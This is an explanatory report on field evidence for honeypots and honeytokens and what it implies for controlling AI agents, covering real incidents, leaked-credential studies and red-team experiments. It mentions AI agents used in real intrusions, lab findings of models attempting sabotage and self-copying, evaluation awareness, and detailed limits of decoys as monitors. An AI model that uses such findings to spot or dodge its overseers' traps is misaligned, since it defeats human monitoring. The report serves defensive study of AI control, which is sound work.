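# What field evidence on cyber deception defenses implies for AI control

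## What are cyber deception defenses, and why consider them for AI control?

Cyber deception means defending a computer network by planting false assets or false information for an intruder to find. These decoys can be imitation servers, spreadsheets of invented salaries, or passwords that open nothing. An intruder who tries to use one reveals their presence, or at least wastes time. In the 1980s, Cliff Stoll of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory planted fake files to track a German hacker. According to an article from Symantec (2003), Stoll included a mailing address in the files so that the hacker could write in for more.

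AI agents are language models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. They now break into networks on behalf of human attackers, and companies also give them wide access to their internal systems. This raises the question of whether traps that catch people would also catch AI agents, which read, plan and type commands much as people do.

### Kinds of decoy

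A honeypot is a decoy machine or service with no real use. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, sorts them by how much an intruder can do inside. A low-interaction honeypot is software that imitates something simple, such as a file server's login prompt, and records what the visitor types. It is cheap and fairly safe, but a skilled attacker can eventually recognize it. A high-interaction honeypot is a real computer running real programs, usually behind a gateway that lets intruders in and restricts what they can send out. It records far more, but an intruder may use it to attack someone else.

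A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data that raises an alert when someone reads or uses it. Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word on a mailing list in 2003, and vendors now often say "canary" instead. The Symantec article's best-known example is a patient record under the name John F. Kennedy in a hospital database. No such patient exists, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping. A fake credit card number works similarly because network sensors can detect that exact string of digits. Decoy documents are also called honeyfiles. Honeypatches are flaws that the defender has quietly repaired but that still look exploitable from outside. *Honeyquest* (2024) includes them in its survey of the field.

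Breadcrumbs are false clues that lead an intruder to a decoy. The Symantec article describes an email planted in a chief financial officer's inbox. The email appears to come from the security help desk and contains a login for the company's finance server, which is a honeypot. Anyone who connects with that login has been reading the officer's mail. If each executive's inbox holds a different password, the defender also learns whose mail the intruder read.

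The industry uses deception terms loosely. *Key Terms* (2022), a glossary from the American research organization MITRE, groups decoys, breadcrumbs and bait under "lures", and limits "honeypot" to simple systems with deliberate weaknesses.

### One planted key, from placement to alert

A fake key to a cloud account illustrates how deception defenses work. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, identify their programs to Amazon with a key made of two text strings, and anyone who holds the key can do whatever the account allows. *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* describes a tool that makes fake keys in bulk and gives each one a single rule that denies every action on every resource. A thief who tries a fake key sees an error, and AWS logs the failed attempt. A small program searches the logs for planted keys, looks up where the key was planted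 and who is responsible for it, and sends an alert. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, notes that the planted file looks just like the one in which a developer would store a real key.

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes a real intrusion involving such keys. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had bought its decoys from Thinkst. It placed fake AWS keys among the stored secrets of its code repositories on GitHub. Some were available to every repository, so that a breach of any one would set them off. Others were each available to only one repository, to show which one an intruder had come in through.

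On Saturday, April 26, 2025, an outsider found that one of Grafana's automated GitHub tasks mistakenly ran code submitted by strangers inside a trusted environment. *Grafana security update* (2025), the company's post-incident review, explains that the attacker hid a command in the name of a submitted branch. The command fetched a script that exposed the environment's credentials. The attacker then ran TruffleHog, a free program that finds credentials and checks which ones still work. It checks an AWS key by sending a harmless request that returns the identity the key belongs to.

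That request reached an AWS account that Thinkst was watching, and an alert appeared in the company's chat system. Staff could tell from the key's location where to look, and they disabled the faulty task and replaced the exposed credentials. The attacker deleted the copied repository and other traces but could not delete a log in someone else's AWS account. When the investigation closed on May 12, the company reported no altered code and no access to production systems or customer data.

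The success depended on the version of the key. TruffleHog recognizes the free version of Thinkst's keys without sending any request to Amazon, so a free key would not have triggered an alert. Grafana Labs describes its alert as immediate, but Thinkst's guide to this kind of decoy, *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, says that Amazon's logging can delay an alert by 2 to 30 minutes. A half-hour delay may be tolerable against a person working by hand, but an automated attacker could carry out most of an attack in that time.

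### Why a touch counts as evidence

Cyber deception defenses rest on the premise that legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so a touch is strong evidence of an intruder. Ordinary intrusion detection has to pick hostile acts out of a vast number of legitimate ones, whereas a honeypot should see no traffic at all. Spitzner illustrates the benefit as ten alerts a day instead of 10,000. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on making honeytokens more convincing, states the premise most strongly, calling any interaction an "unambiguous policy violation".

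Opening a decoy file doesn't prove malicious intent. According to the Symantec article, whoever opens a fake research plan may be a confused employee, and a defender needs other evidence to establish intent. Before Grafana Labs announced its decoys internally, a handful of staff set them off just by poking around, and the security team had to ask each of them why. Telling staff about the decoys reduces such false alarms, but it also warns any insider who means harm.

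The premise is a claim about how much more likely an intruder is to touch a decoy than a legitimate user is. The rate of accidental touches matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an intruder touches a certain decoy on 30% of the days they are active, a legitimate user touches it by accident on one working day in 100,000, and one user-day in 100,000 belongs to an intruder. On a given day, an intruder is then 30,000 times as likely as a legitimate user to touch the decoy, but only about 23% of touches come from intruders, because legitimate user-days far outnumber intruder user-days. If accidents fall to one working day in a million, the share rises to 75%. A defender who has never measured the accident rate does not know which of these situations they are in.

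A good decoy therefore has to fool intruders but not legitimate users. *Bait and Snitch*, a Columbia University paper by Voris, Jermyn and colleagues, defines a decoy as perfectly believable if an attacker shown it beside a real file is equally likely to choose either, and as fully "differentiable" if a legitimate user always recognizes it as fake. These aims conflict, but a decoy can meet both because people know their own files and can remember which ones are fabricated, while an intruder cannot. Placement also helps. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises putting decoys where attackers expect something valuable and legitimate users rarely look. He considers planted web links the most prone to false alarms, since people click on them and indexing programs fetch every link they find.

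### Detection, delay and deterrence

Defenders want decoys to do several jobs, and success at one says little about the others.

Detection means learning that an intruder is present. The intruder has to touch a decoy only once and need not be fooled for long. The AWS key does little besides detect, since a thief who tries it gets only an error message and has nothing to explore. It can also raise an alert after the theft, when the thief tries it from their own machine, even if nobody noticed the original break-in. Its weakness, which Spitzner identified for all honeypots, is that a decoy registers only what touches it, so an intruder who goes straight to the real database sets off none of the decoys.

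Delay, or diversion, means using up the intruder's time and effort on false targets. The decoy must hold up under some inspection to keep the intruder engaged, though some forms of delay involve no persuasion. Spitzner describes "sticky" honeypots such as LaBrea Tarpit, which exploit the rules of network traffic: they answer a scanning worm, then signal that they have no room to receive data, so the connection hangs. Other methods confuse a human attacker about which machines are real, and these may not work on software.

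Deterrence means that attackers stay away, or give up early, because they know that decoys exist. It requires defenders to publicize their decoys, whereas detection usually works better when decoys are secret. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that in trials Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran with 121 organizations, 90% preferred not to advertise their decoys. Deterrence is also the hardest of these effects to observe, because when it works, no intrusion takes place.

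### Two kinds of AI agent

AI control is the set of safeguards that aim to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Decoys are an obvious candidate because a planted credential can record that a model used it, without anyone having to interpret the model's reasoning. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay by an engineer with a background in network security, proposes planting fake credentials to catch misbehaving agents, as honeypots catch intruders, and expects a false alarm rate near zero.

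Whether that expectation holds depends on the kind of agent. One kind is an AI agent that attacks a network from outside. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing mainly from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, review the evidence on such attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could each complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, though only against small and weakly defended networks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose honeypots designed specifically to attract and study such agents.

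Here the premise carries over almost unchanged. The agent has no right to be on the network, so contact with a decoy is as suspicious as it would be from a human intruder. This is true whether or not the model is misaligned, since it may be doing exactly what its operator asked. Industry advice has mostly addressed this case. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance recommended deception in guidance on the kind of attacks that Mythos makes possible, and that OpenAI recommended it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Thinkst has an interest in publicizing these recommendations.

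The other case is a company's own agent, which resembles an insider because it already has access. Google DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap for AI control treats untrusted internal agents as potential "insider threats" (Shah and Flynn 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents*). *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues 2026) details the comparison for government agencies. The official American definition of insider risk requires authorized access and harm that results from its use, "wittingly or unwittingly", so malice is not necessary. AI models now have the access, and in laboratory tests they have shown behavior such as sabotage and attempts to copy themselves elsewhere, though Pistillo and colleagues add that such results do not establish how a model will behave once deployed.

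The comparison also brings in the difficulties of catching insiders. Voris and colleagues consider honeypots of limited use against people inside an organization, who typically know where the real data is and have no need to explore. Honeytokens are better suited to catching insiders because they can be placed among the real data. But the assumption that insiders know where to look holds less well for an internal agent. An employee learns over months which files are real, while an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one does not, and searching through unfamiliar files may be a large part of its job. Practitioners already allow for this. Zeltser, for example, tells readers who plant a fake tool server in their own agent's settings to disable it for that agent, so that the agent does not set off the alarm during ordinary work.

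### What the evidence can show

The evidence on decoys varies in quality. Controlled experiments are the strongest evidence of whether a decoy changes what an attacker does, followed by trials in working networks, then real incidents, then questionnaires. Vendors' tests can take any of these forms, but they deserve less weight because vendors have an interest in the result.

In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) draws on experience leading deception research at the US National Security Agency to describe the trade-offs at the top of that order. An early case study followed one team of three red teamers, professionals who attack systems to test them, through four exercises on a live network. They used their own tools and explained their decisions aloud. The setting was realistic, but there was no comparison group, and the team learned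 from one exercise to the next. The later Tularosa Study gave more than 130 professionals the same laptop and an identical test network, so researchers could attribute differences to the decoys. It was less realistic, however, because participants had only two days and faced no live defenders.

Both studies used red teamers as stand-ins for criminals and spies, and Ferguson-Walter doubts that a rigorous experiment on unauthorized attackers will ever be possible. Research on AI agents has an advantage here, because experimenters can often test the same model an attacker would use and run it hundreds of times. But a model may recognize that it could be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may make its behavior in the laboratory a poor predictor of its behavior elsewhere.

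Trials in working networks involve real staff, real clutter and sometimes real intruders, so they are the best source of evidence on false alarm rates and the practical difficulties of running decoys. They provide weaker evidence on effectiveness, because intrusions are rare and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Organizers of the British trials found outcomes hard to measure.

A real incident proves that a decoy can catch a genuine attacker, which no exercise can. Published incidents don't give a detection rate, though, because companies have little reason to publicize the intrusions their decoys missed. Grafana Labs judged that it would have taken longer to detect the April 2025 attack without its decoys. This is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate of what would have happened. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes another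 attack, in May 2026, in which attackers stole a copy of the company's codebase. Two incidents, one caught by a decoy and one that ended in theft, are too few to calculate a detection rate.

Questionnaires are a quick and cheap way to compare many decoy designs before building any of them. *Honeyquest* uses questions built around pieces of code to measure how enticing people find different decoys. But the answers record what people say they would attack, with no network in front of them and nothing at stake.

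Vendors have the most data and the strongest incentive to report it selectively. Ferguson-Walter found little public evidence that any particular commercial product is effective, and no standard test for comparing products. Ferguson-Walter thinks the main reason is that customers do not ask for evidence.

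## How often do decoys catch human intruders and insiders?

The detection rate of decoys is the share of intrusions they catch. A company can count the intrusions its decoys caught, but it rarely knows how many took place, because some go unnoticed. If its honeytokens raise three genuine alerts in a year, it may have caught all three of its intruders or three out of thirty. Most field reports therefore count alerts, which does not show how often decoys work.

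Researchers get around this by creating the missing number themselves. Some leak decoy passwords to criminals and measure the share of passwords that anyone tries. That share can be high even when most intruders try none of them. Others ask volunteers to steal from a computer that contains decoys and measure the share of volunteers who touch one. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, but the researchers choose the volunteers, tell them what to look for and place the decoys.

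### The British trials

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made the broadest attempt to gather evidence from working organizations. When the agency was still looking for participants, Greenberg reported for the news site Digit that it wanted evidence on how cyber deception is used and how well it works at a national scale. It published its first findings in December 2025. The work involved 121 organizations, 14 commercial suppliers and 10 product trials, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. The settings ranged from cloud services to operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The agency also interviewed users, so some of the 121 organizations may have contributed opinions and experience without testing a product.

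The agency wanted to know whether decoys help defenders see what is happening on their systems, help them hunt for intruders, and influence how attackers behave. Its findings on visibility were positive. Most organizations thought deception could be valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of attack and learning about attackers. The agency also found that decoys can provide visibility in many systems, including old and specialized ones.

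These are mostly judgments by people who tried or considered the tools. ITPro reports a lack of "outcome-based metrics", and neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine gives the number of intrusions that decoys caught, the time from break-in to alert, the number of false alarms, or a comparison with similar organizations that had no decoys. The trials are therefore evidence that many kinds of organizations can run decoys and find them useful, but they don't yet support any particular detection rate.

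The agency could estimate a detection rate without knowing about every intrusion, by checking how many of the intrusions discovered by other means had also triggered a decoy. Suppose that antivirus software, outside tip-offs and ransom notes reveal 40 intrusions at organizations with decoys, and that the decoys had also raised an alert in 10 of them. The estimated detection rate would be 25%. This assumes that the 40 are typical of all intrusions, which is doubtful. A clumsy intruder is likely to set off every kind of alarm, so the true rate would probably be lower.

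Such a count needs many intrusions, and the agency's planned deployment is large enough to observe them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the plans include at least 5,000 decoy systems on the British internet, 20,000 inside internal networks, 200,000 in cloud environments and two million honeytokens. But the organizations would have to report breaches in which their decoys raised no alert, as well as the alerts.

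### An alert and a theft at Grafana Labs

The fake Amazon key that exposed an intruder at Grafana Labs in April 2025 was one of thousands of honeytokens in the company's code and infrastructure. According to Grafana Labs, the intruder saved the stolen credentials in an encrypted file and used one of them to repeat the attack on four private repositories.

The alert came on a weekend, but Grafana had engineers awake in other time zones. They replaced the exposed credentials, disabled the automated workflows in all public repositories, and froze all software deployments. The freeze delayed the company's announcement of the incident because its website is deployed from code, so staff had to post the announcement by hand.

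It is harder to establish how much damage the alert prevented. Grafana Labs believes that the intruder meant to collect credentials and stay hidden until they were useful, and it cites a finding by the security firm Mandiant that thieves wait 11 days on average before exploiting stolen credentials. The company says the alert let it contain the intrusion "within minutes", when the intruder might otherwise have had those days to prepare. But its post-incident review describes the exposed credentials as inactive and as requiring further access to exploit. If they were already inactive when the intruder took them, most could have done little harm, although at least one worked well enough to give the intruder a way into the private repositories.

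The 11-day figure also points to a weakness of fake keys, which raise an alert only when someone tries them. This thief happened to test the stolen credentials promptly, but one who stored them all for 11 days and then tried a genuine key first would have had a long head start.

According to the timeline from Grafana Labs (2026), the security team in the May 2026 attack, by contrast, learned of the theft about 43 hours after it began, when the attackers had already published a ransom demand. Malicious code hidden in a widely used software package had run on Grafana's machines on May 11 and leaked credentials. The company detected the activity that day and replaced the credentials it believed were affected, but missed one. Attackers used it to copy all of the company's repositories, starting in the early afternoon of May 14.

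The timeline mentions no alert from a decoy, but Grafana Labs does not explain how it noticed the first activity on May 11, so a honeytoken may have played a part. Decoys could also have missed the theft, because copying a repository does not copy the secrets that GitHub stores separately. A fake key inside the copied files raises no alert until someone tries it, and attackers who want the code itself have no need to do that.

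### Passwords leaked on purpose

Researchers can test decoys on real offenders by leaking a known number of decoys to criminals. For *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016) created 100 Gmail accounts for the staff of an invented company. Each account held 200 to 300 emails from executives at the bankrupt energy firm Enron, made public during legal proceedings, with the names and dates changed. The researchers posted the passwords of 50 accounts on paste sites, where anyone can share text, and 30 on open hacker forums. They exposed the other 20 to password-stealing malware by logging in from computers they had infected.

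Over seven months, intruders entered 90 of the 100 accounts: 41 of those leaked on paste sites, all 30 leaked on forums and 19 of those exposed to malware. Within 25 days, the paste-site accounts had received 80% of their visits, the forum accounts 60% and the malware accounts 40%. Ten accounts leaked on Russian paste sites had no visitors for more than two months. Visits to the malware accounts jumped after about 30 days and again after about 100, perhaps because the original thieves had sold the passwords. Computer Weekly's *How long does it take to get owned?* (2019) describes a similar experiment in which the quickest intruder used a leaked password after 34 minutes.

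In 224 of 326 distinct visits, the intruder only logged in. In 82, the intruder searched for valuable information, such as financial details, and in 36, the intruder changed the password and locked the researchers out. Onaolapo and colleagues suspect that some of those who left immediately were experienced criminals who had noticed something wrong with the account. Leaving early hardly affects detection, because the login already reveals the intruder.

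The 90% figure is still a poor guide to how often a leaked honeytoken would attract someone in ordinary conditions. At the researchers' request, Google had switched off these accounts' suspicious-login filters, which would have blocked most of the visits.

*Sweeter than honey* (Stibbe, Ruiter and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such conditions matter. In 2022 the researchers leaked 176 Gmail accounts on a hacker forum, in eight posts of 22 accounts each. By then Google required anyone signing in from a new device to enter a code sent by text message. The code could be sent to any phone number, and the researchers said so in their posts. Over 60 days, people entered the correct password for 57 of the 176 accounts (32%) but got fully into only 12 (6.8%).

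A defender who can see failed logins would count all 57 as detections, so the extra login step reduces detection less than the 6.8% suggests. Even so, 32% is far below the 30 out of 30 for forum accounts in the earlier study. Stibbe and colleagues think the login code's reputation may have deterred people from trying. They also mention that their eight posts came from new forum members with no reputation, that few people saw the posts, and that two of the posts disappeared from the forum. They monitored the accounts for two months, compared with seven for Onaolapo and colleagues.

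The wording of the leak seemed to matter too. People tried 48 of the 88 accounts whose posts promised access to services such as PayPal and Netflix, compared with 9 of the 88 whose posts didn't. But accounts in the same post share the same readers, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of eight posts than of 176 accounts. The effect also lost statistical significance when the researchers left out a single influential observation.

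The forum data also hints at how many people had the chance to take the decoy, a number such studies normally lack. Most forum members had to reply to a post before they could see its passwords. The six posts with surviving statistics drew 87 replies, each of which revealed passwords for 22 accounts, yet the researchers recorded only 74 login attempts across all eight posts. Most people who obtained the passwords probably tried few or none of them. A leaked decoy can therefore attract someone quickly and still fail to detect most of the people who see it.

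### Volunteers at a colleague's computer

The criminals in these studies had to reach the decoys from outside, whereas an insider already has access to the files, as a company's own AI agent would. Ben Salem's doctoral thesis at Columbia University, *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2012), studies an intermediate case, the masquerader, who uses someone else's account, for instance by sitting down at a computer a colleague left unlocked. The decoy experiments in the thesis also appear in the conference paper *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011), so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

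The decoys were documents such as tax forms, medical records and card statements. Each contained a hidden marker, and software on the computer raised an alert whenever someone read, copied or compressed a marked file. To measure detection, Ben Salem asked 40 volunteers to act as masqueraders looking for information they could exploit for money. They searched a laboratory computer where Ben Salem had planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys among more than 100,000 files. To measure false alarms, Ben Salem had 52 computer science students plant the same numbers of decoys on their own computers and keep working for about a week.

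| Decoys on the computer | Masqueraders caught | Average time to first touch | Accidental touches by 13 legitimate users in about a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 minutes | 2 |
| 20 | 10 of 10 | 1.2 minutes | 6 |
| 30 | 10 of 10 | 1.6 minutes | 9 |
| 40 | 10 of 10 | 1.3 minutes | 24 |

Every masquerader touched a decoy within ten minutes, and 27 of the 40 did so within two. Ben Salem concludes that the true detection rate in these conditions is very probably at least 90%. The separate groups are too small to support much, because detecting ten out of ten masqueraders is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. Going from 10 decoys to 20 made detection faster, but using more than 20 only added false alarms, and Ben Salem recommends 20.

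The placement of decoys mattered more than their number. Nobody touched nine of the forty decoys. Another caught 28 masqueraders, and it caused no false alarms when placed in the same location on the students' computers. The decoys that masqueraders opened most often were in folders on the desktop. One of these, a medical test result, attracted more people than financial documents in less visible places, although it was of little use to someone looking for money. The two slowest detections took around ten minutes and involved people with unusual plans. One was looking for traces of online banking in the browser, and the other expected the valuable files to be in the administrator's folders. Their computers had 40 and 30 decoys, mostly in places where they did not look.

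The main reservation about the detection rate is that the volunteers did not know there might be decoys, and Ben Salem explicitly excludes attackers who do know. The volunteers were also doing an assigned task with nothing at stake, whereas someone stealing from a real colleague might search more cautiously.

These users sometimes touched decoys by accident, although it is commonly assumed that nobody does. In about a week, 13 people with ten decoys each produced two false alarms, or roughly one for every 45 days of computer use, even though they had planted the decoys themselves and the researcher ignored all alerts from the first hour. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would get about 150 false alarms a week. With the recommended 20 decoys per computer, it would get about 460. Even with ten, only about one alert in 2,200 would be genuine if one user-day in 100,000 again belongs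 to an intruder and every intruder touches a decoy.

A company could have fewer accidents than this by choosing its decoy locations well. Accidents occurred in only 15 of the 40 most popular locations. The downloads folder had the most, with nine, but one person caused eight of them. The music folder came next, probably because media players scan it for new songs and open every file. Users can't prevent this kind of accident by knowing which files are fake, because a program opens them. Like a media player, a company's own AI agent wouldn't know which files to avoid unless someone told it.

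Counting touches also helps to separate thieves from other users. In another comparison, with 30 decoys, ten volunteers given a malicious task averaged nine touches each, while twenty who used the same computer for benign or neutral tasks made almost none. A defender could therefore wait for several touches before reacting, but the alert would come later, and one of the students with 40 decoys on their own computer also reached nine touches in a week. Ben Salem prefers to combine the decoys with a statistical profile of how each user normally searches for files. The profile alone wrongly flagged 1.12% of normal activity, and also requiring evidence from a decoy reduced this to 0.77%.

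### Fake records among real ones

A masquerader has no right to be on the computer, so opening any file is suspicious. Ben Salem points out that this does not hold for a true insider. An employee with permission to use a system may open a decoy during ordinary work, so the evidence has to come from what they do with it afterward.

Shabtai and colleagues built an experiment on that principle, published as *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016). They first developed a way to generate fake records automatically and found that people had difficulty telling them from real ones. They then tested whether such records would expose misuse. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes the setup. Students played bankers who earned a commission for each loan they approved. They could earn more by breaking the rules and referring the customer to a private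 lender. Some of the loan requests were fake, and referring one of these exposed the banker.

*WiP* reports that when 20% of the requests were fake, 100% of the referred loans were detected. But a fake request can reveal only its own misuse, so the figure more plausibly means that every student who referred loans was caught at least once. *Honeytokens to detect, prevent, and remediate insider threats* (2016), a blog post by a reader of the original study, reports that there were 173 participants and that detection with 10% fakes was fairly good but clearly worse than with 20%. It also reports that only four participants escaped detection, but not whether those four cheated or were honest, so we cannot calculate a detection rate for the whole experiment.

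The share of fake records strongly affects how likely an insider is to misuse one. If a fraction *f* of the records is fake, and an insider who cannot tell fake records from real ones misuses *n* records chosen at random, the chance of misusing at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Records misused | 1% fake | 10% fake | 20% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 89% |
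| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99% |

The perfect result therefore depends on the game's high share of fakes and on players cheating repeatedly. Few real databases could include so many fakes. A bank with a million genuine customers would have to invent 250,000 more to make a fifth of its records fake, and its honest staff would spend a fifth of their time on fake customers. If a more practical 1% of records were fake, an insider who looked up and sold one customer's details would almost certainly escape. An insider who copied the whole database would take every fake too, but the bank would learn of the theft only if someone later used a fake record in a way the bank could see.

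This design should produce fewer false alarms. An honest banker can handle fake loans without raising an alert, because only the forbidden referral triggers one. An accidental referral can still cause a false alarm, but the media player problem disappears. The drawback is that the defender has to define misuse in advance and be able to observe it. That is easy when the only way to cheat is to press a particular button, but much harder when an employee can photograph the screen.

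### What selective publication does to the record

Successful decoys make better stories than failed ones. Grafana Labs covered its 2025 decoy alert in an announcement, a post-incident review and a long article about honeytokens. Andersson and Moore's talk, *Lessons from that security incident when everything went wrong*, describes it again. A reader who collects success stories could easily count this one several times.

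Selective publication can greatly distort estimates of how often decoys work. Suppose 100 companies with decoys suffer a break-in, and the decoys catch 20 of the intruders. If half of the companies that caught the intruder publish an account, and one in twenty of the others does, readers will find ten successes and four failures. The decoys will appear to work 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Even a careful reading of the published cases would not reveal the error, because each account would be accurate.

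Security companies also have a commercial interest in presenting the evidence favorably. *Beyond the Perimeter*, an article on the website of the security company Horizon3.ai, describes the British trials as "impartial, real-world validation" of deception. The article comes from a partner in the program and promotes a commercial product. The agency was more cautious and reported that the measures needed to judge outcomes were still missing.

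Academic studies have some protection against selective publication. Stibbe and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods before they saw any data, and they reported that most of their decoys attracted nobody. The insider experiments have less protection, because nobody knows how many similar experiments went unpublished after volunteers didn't touch the decoys.

Even a company that is open about a breach may not mention decoys that failed to detect the attacker. Investigators ask how the attacker got in, what they took and how to prevent another breach. A decoy that raised no alert did not cause the breach, so there is no obvious reason to report it. When a report doesn't mention decoys, readers can't tell whether the company had any along the attacker's path. Grafana Labs' review of the 2026 theft, for example, is unusually detailed, with times to the minute, but does not mention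 honeytokens.

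## How do decoys and warnings change what human attackers do?

A decoy can detect an intruder without slowing them down. Researchers have to compare similar attackers doing the same task with and without decoys to find out whether decoys also impede an attack, and whether it matters that attackers know about them. A group around Kimberly Ferguson-Walter at the US National Security Agency ran the largest experiments of this kind.

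### One team, four exercises

The group began with a case study of three red teamers on a live network, first published in 2017 as *Friend or Faux*. In the first exercise, the team did not know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network. According to Ferguson-Walter, 83% of the team's exploits (attempts to use a specific software flaw) targeted decoys. The team favored machines that seemed to run Windows XP, an old and vulnerable system. When their attacks failed, they blamed their typing or their tools and did not question whether the machines were real.

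Before the second exercise, the researchers told the team that the network contained decoys and that the team had fallen for them. The team became more cautious and switched from Windows XP machines to Windows 7 ones, but this didn't help, because there were decoys of both kinds. For the third exercise, the researchers removed the decoys but told the team they were there. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labeled some real machines as decoys, and never concluded that there were none. *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020) quotes a team member who admired a real machine as "very well cloaked" because they were sure that one of its user names, which was also real, had to be fake.

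In the fourth exercise, the team received the decoy system's manual and marketing material in advance. They still found decoys harder to identify than they expected, but they now knew what set off an alert. They avoided detection, but had to fall back on slower, older methods.

These exercises suggest that a vague warning hinders attackers and a detailed one helps them, although the team was also gaining experience throughout.

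### The design of the Tularosa Study

The Tularosa Study avoided this complication by using different people for each condition. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the setup, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results. The researchers analyzed data from 123 of the 139 professional red teamers who took part, excluding the other 16 mostly because of a late start or faulty data collection.

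Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated company network, with 25 Windows machines, 25 Linux machines and 130 user accounts. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every exploit or login attempt against them failed. The instructions for about half of all participants also included the sentence "There may be deception on the network." The four resulting groups had neither decoys nor a warning, a warning only, decoys only, or both.

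Participants played hackers who already had a foothold in the company. They had to learn as much as possible about valuable targets and find working exploits, without endangering future operations. Hacking competitions usually award points for finding planted files called flags. The researchers left flags out so that participants would decide what was worth attacking, but this made success harder to score. They inferred it from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings, chat messages and end-of-day reports, and replayed the traffic through intrusion detection software to see what it would have detected.

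Several of the measures below involve EternalBlue, a well-known exploit against unpatched Windows machines. The researchers had deliberately left some of the real machines vulnerable to it, and some decoys appeared vulnerable too.

| Measure (first day) | No decoys, no warning | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
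| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue success messages on screen, total | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages on screen, total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Valuable files taken, total | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |

### What the decoys did

Participants made less progress when decoys were present. They reported fewer successful exploits, aimed commands at fewer real machines (23 on average, compared with 32) and sent 25% less data to real machines. Six of the 60 participants with decoys took valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 without. The difference in files taken was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant.

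Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. This is not surprising, because a single packet sent to any decoy triggered an alert, and anyone who scans the whole network sends packets to every decoy.

Ferguson-Walter also found that 52% of the commands containing a machine's address were aimed at decoys. Half the machines on the network were decoys, so attackers choosing targets at random would have produced about the same figure. The decoys took up attackers' effort because they were numerous and hard to tell from real machines, and there is no sign that they were especially attractive. In the pilot, by contrast, decoys received more than four times as many exploits as their share of the machines would predict.

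Adding 50 decoys also doubled the size of the network. The researchers considered replacing half of the real machines with decoys, which would have kept the size constant, but chose to add decoys because defenders normally do so. The experiment fairly tests what happens when a company installs decoys, but it can't show how much of the slowdown came from deception rather than the larger network. Fifty extra real machines with no exploitable flaws might have wasted about as much of the attackers' time, though they would have cost more and raised no alerts.

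### What the warning added

The study's main finding is that decoys combined with a warning had the largest effect on attackers, compared with a group that had neither. In the group with neither, 53% of participants tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% in the group with both. This contradicts the common view that decoys work only if they are secret.

Participants who had been warned about deception touched a decoy sooner than those who had decoys but no warning, after 12 minutes on average compared with 21. They also set off more decoy alerts, about 19,700 each compared with 12,100, and selected twice as many decoys as targets in Metasploit, a popular attack tool. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues think the warning made people hunt for the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

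But the warned participants engaged less deeply with each decoy. Only 11 of the 30 tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of the 30 who had no warning. The unwarned group also saw almost three times as many EternalBlue failure messages, probably because they kept repeating an attack they thought should work. The warning seems to have led people to check many machines briefly instead of repeatedly attacking a few.

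The researchers interpret the drop in login attempts as a sign that warned participants made less progress, but it could also mean that they had learned to avoid suspicious machines. Ferguson-Walter's dissertation rejects this second explanation because warned participants misidentified more machines, mostly by treating decoys as real. Only one participant in the study correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

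The evidence that decoys slow attackers is stronger than the evidence that a warning slows them further. Much of the support for the main finding comes from comparing the group that had decoys and a warning with the group that had neither, and the decoys alone could explain much of that difference. The two groups with decoys, only one of which was warned, reported similar numbers of successful exploits, 1.9 and 2.3. They differed more clearly in how they interacted with decoys than in their success against real machines.

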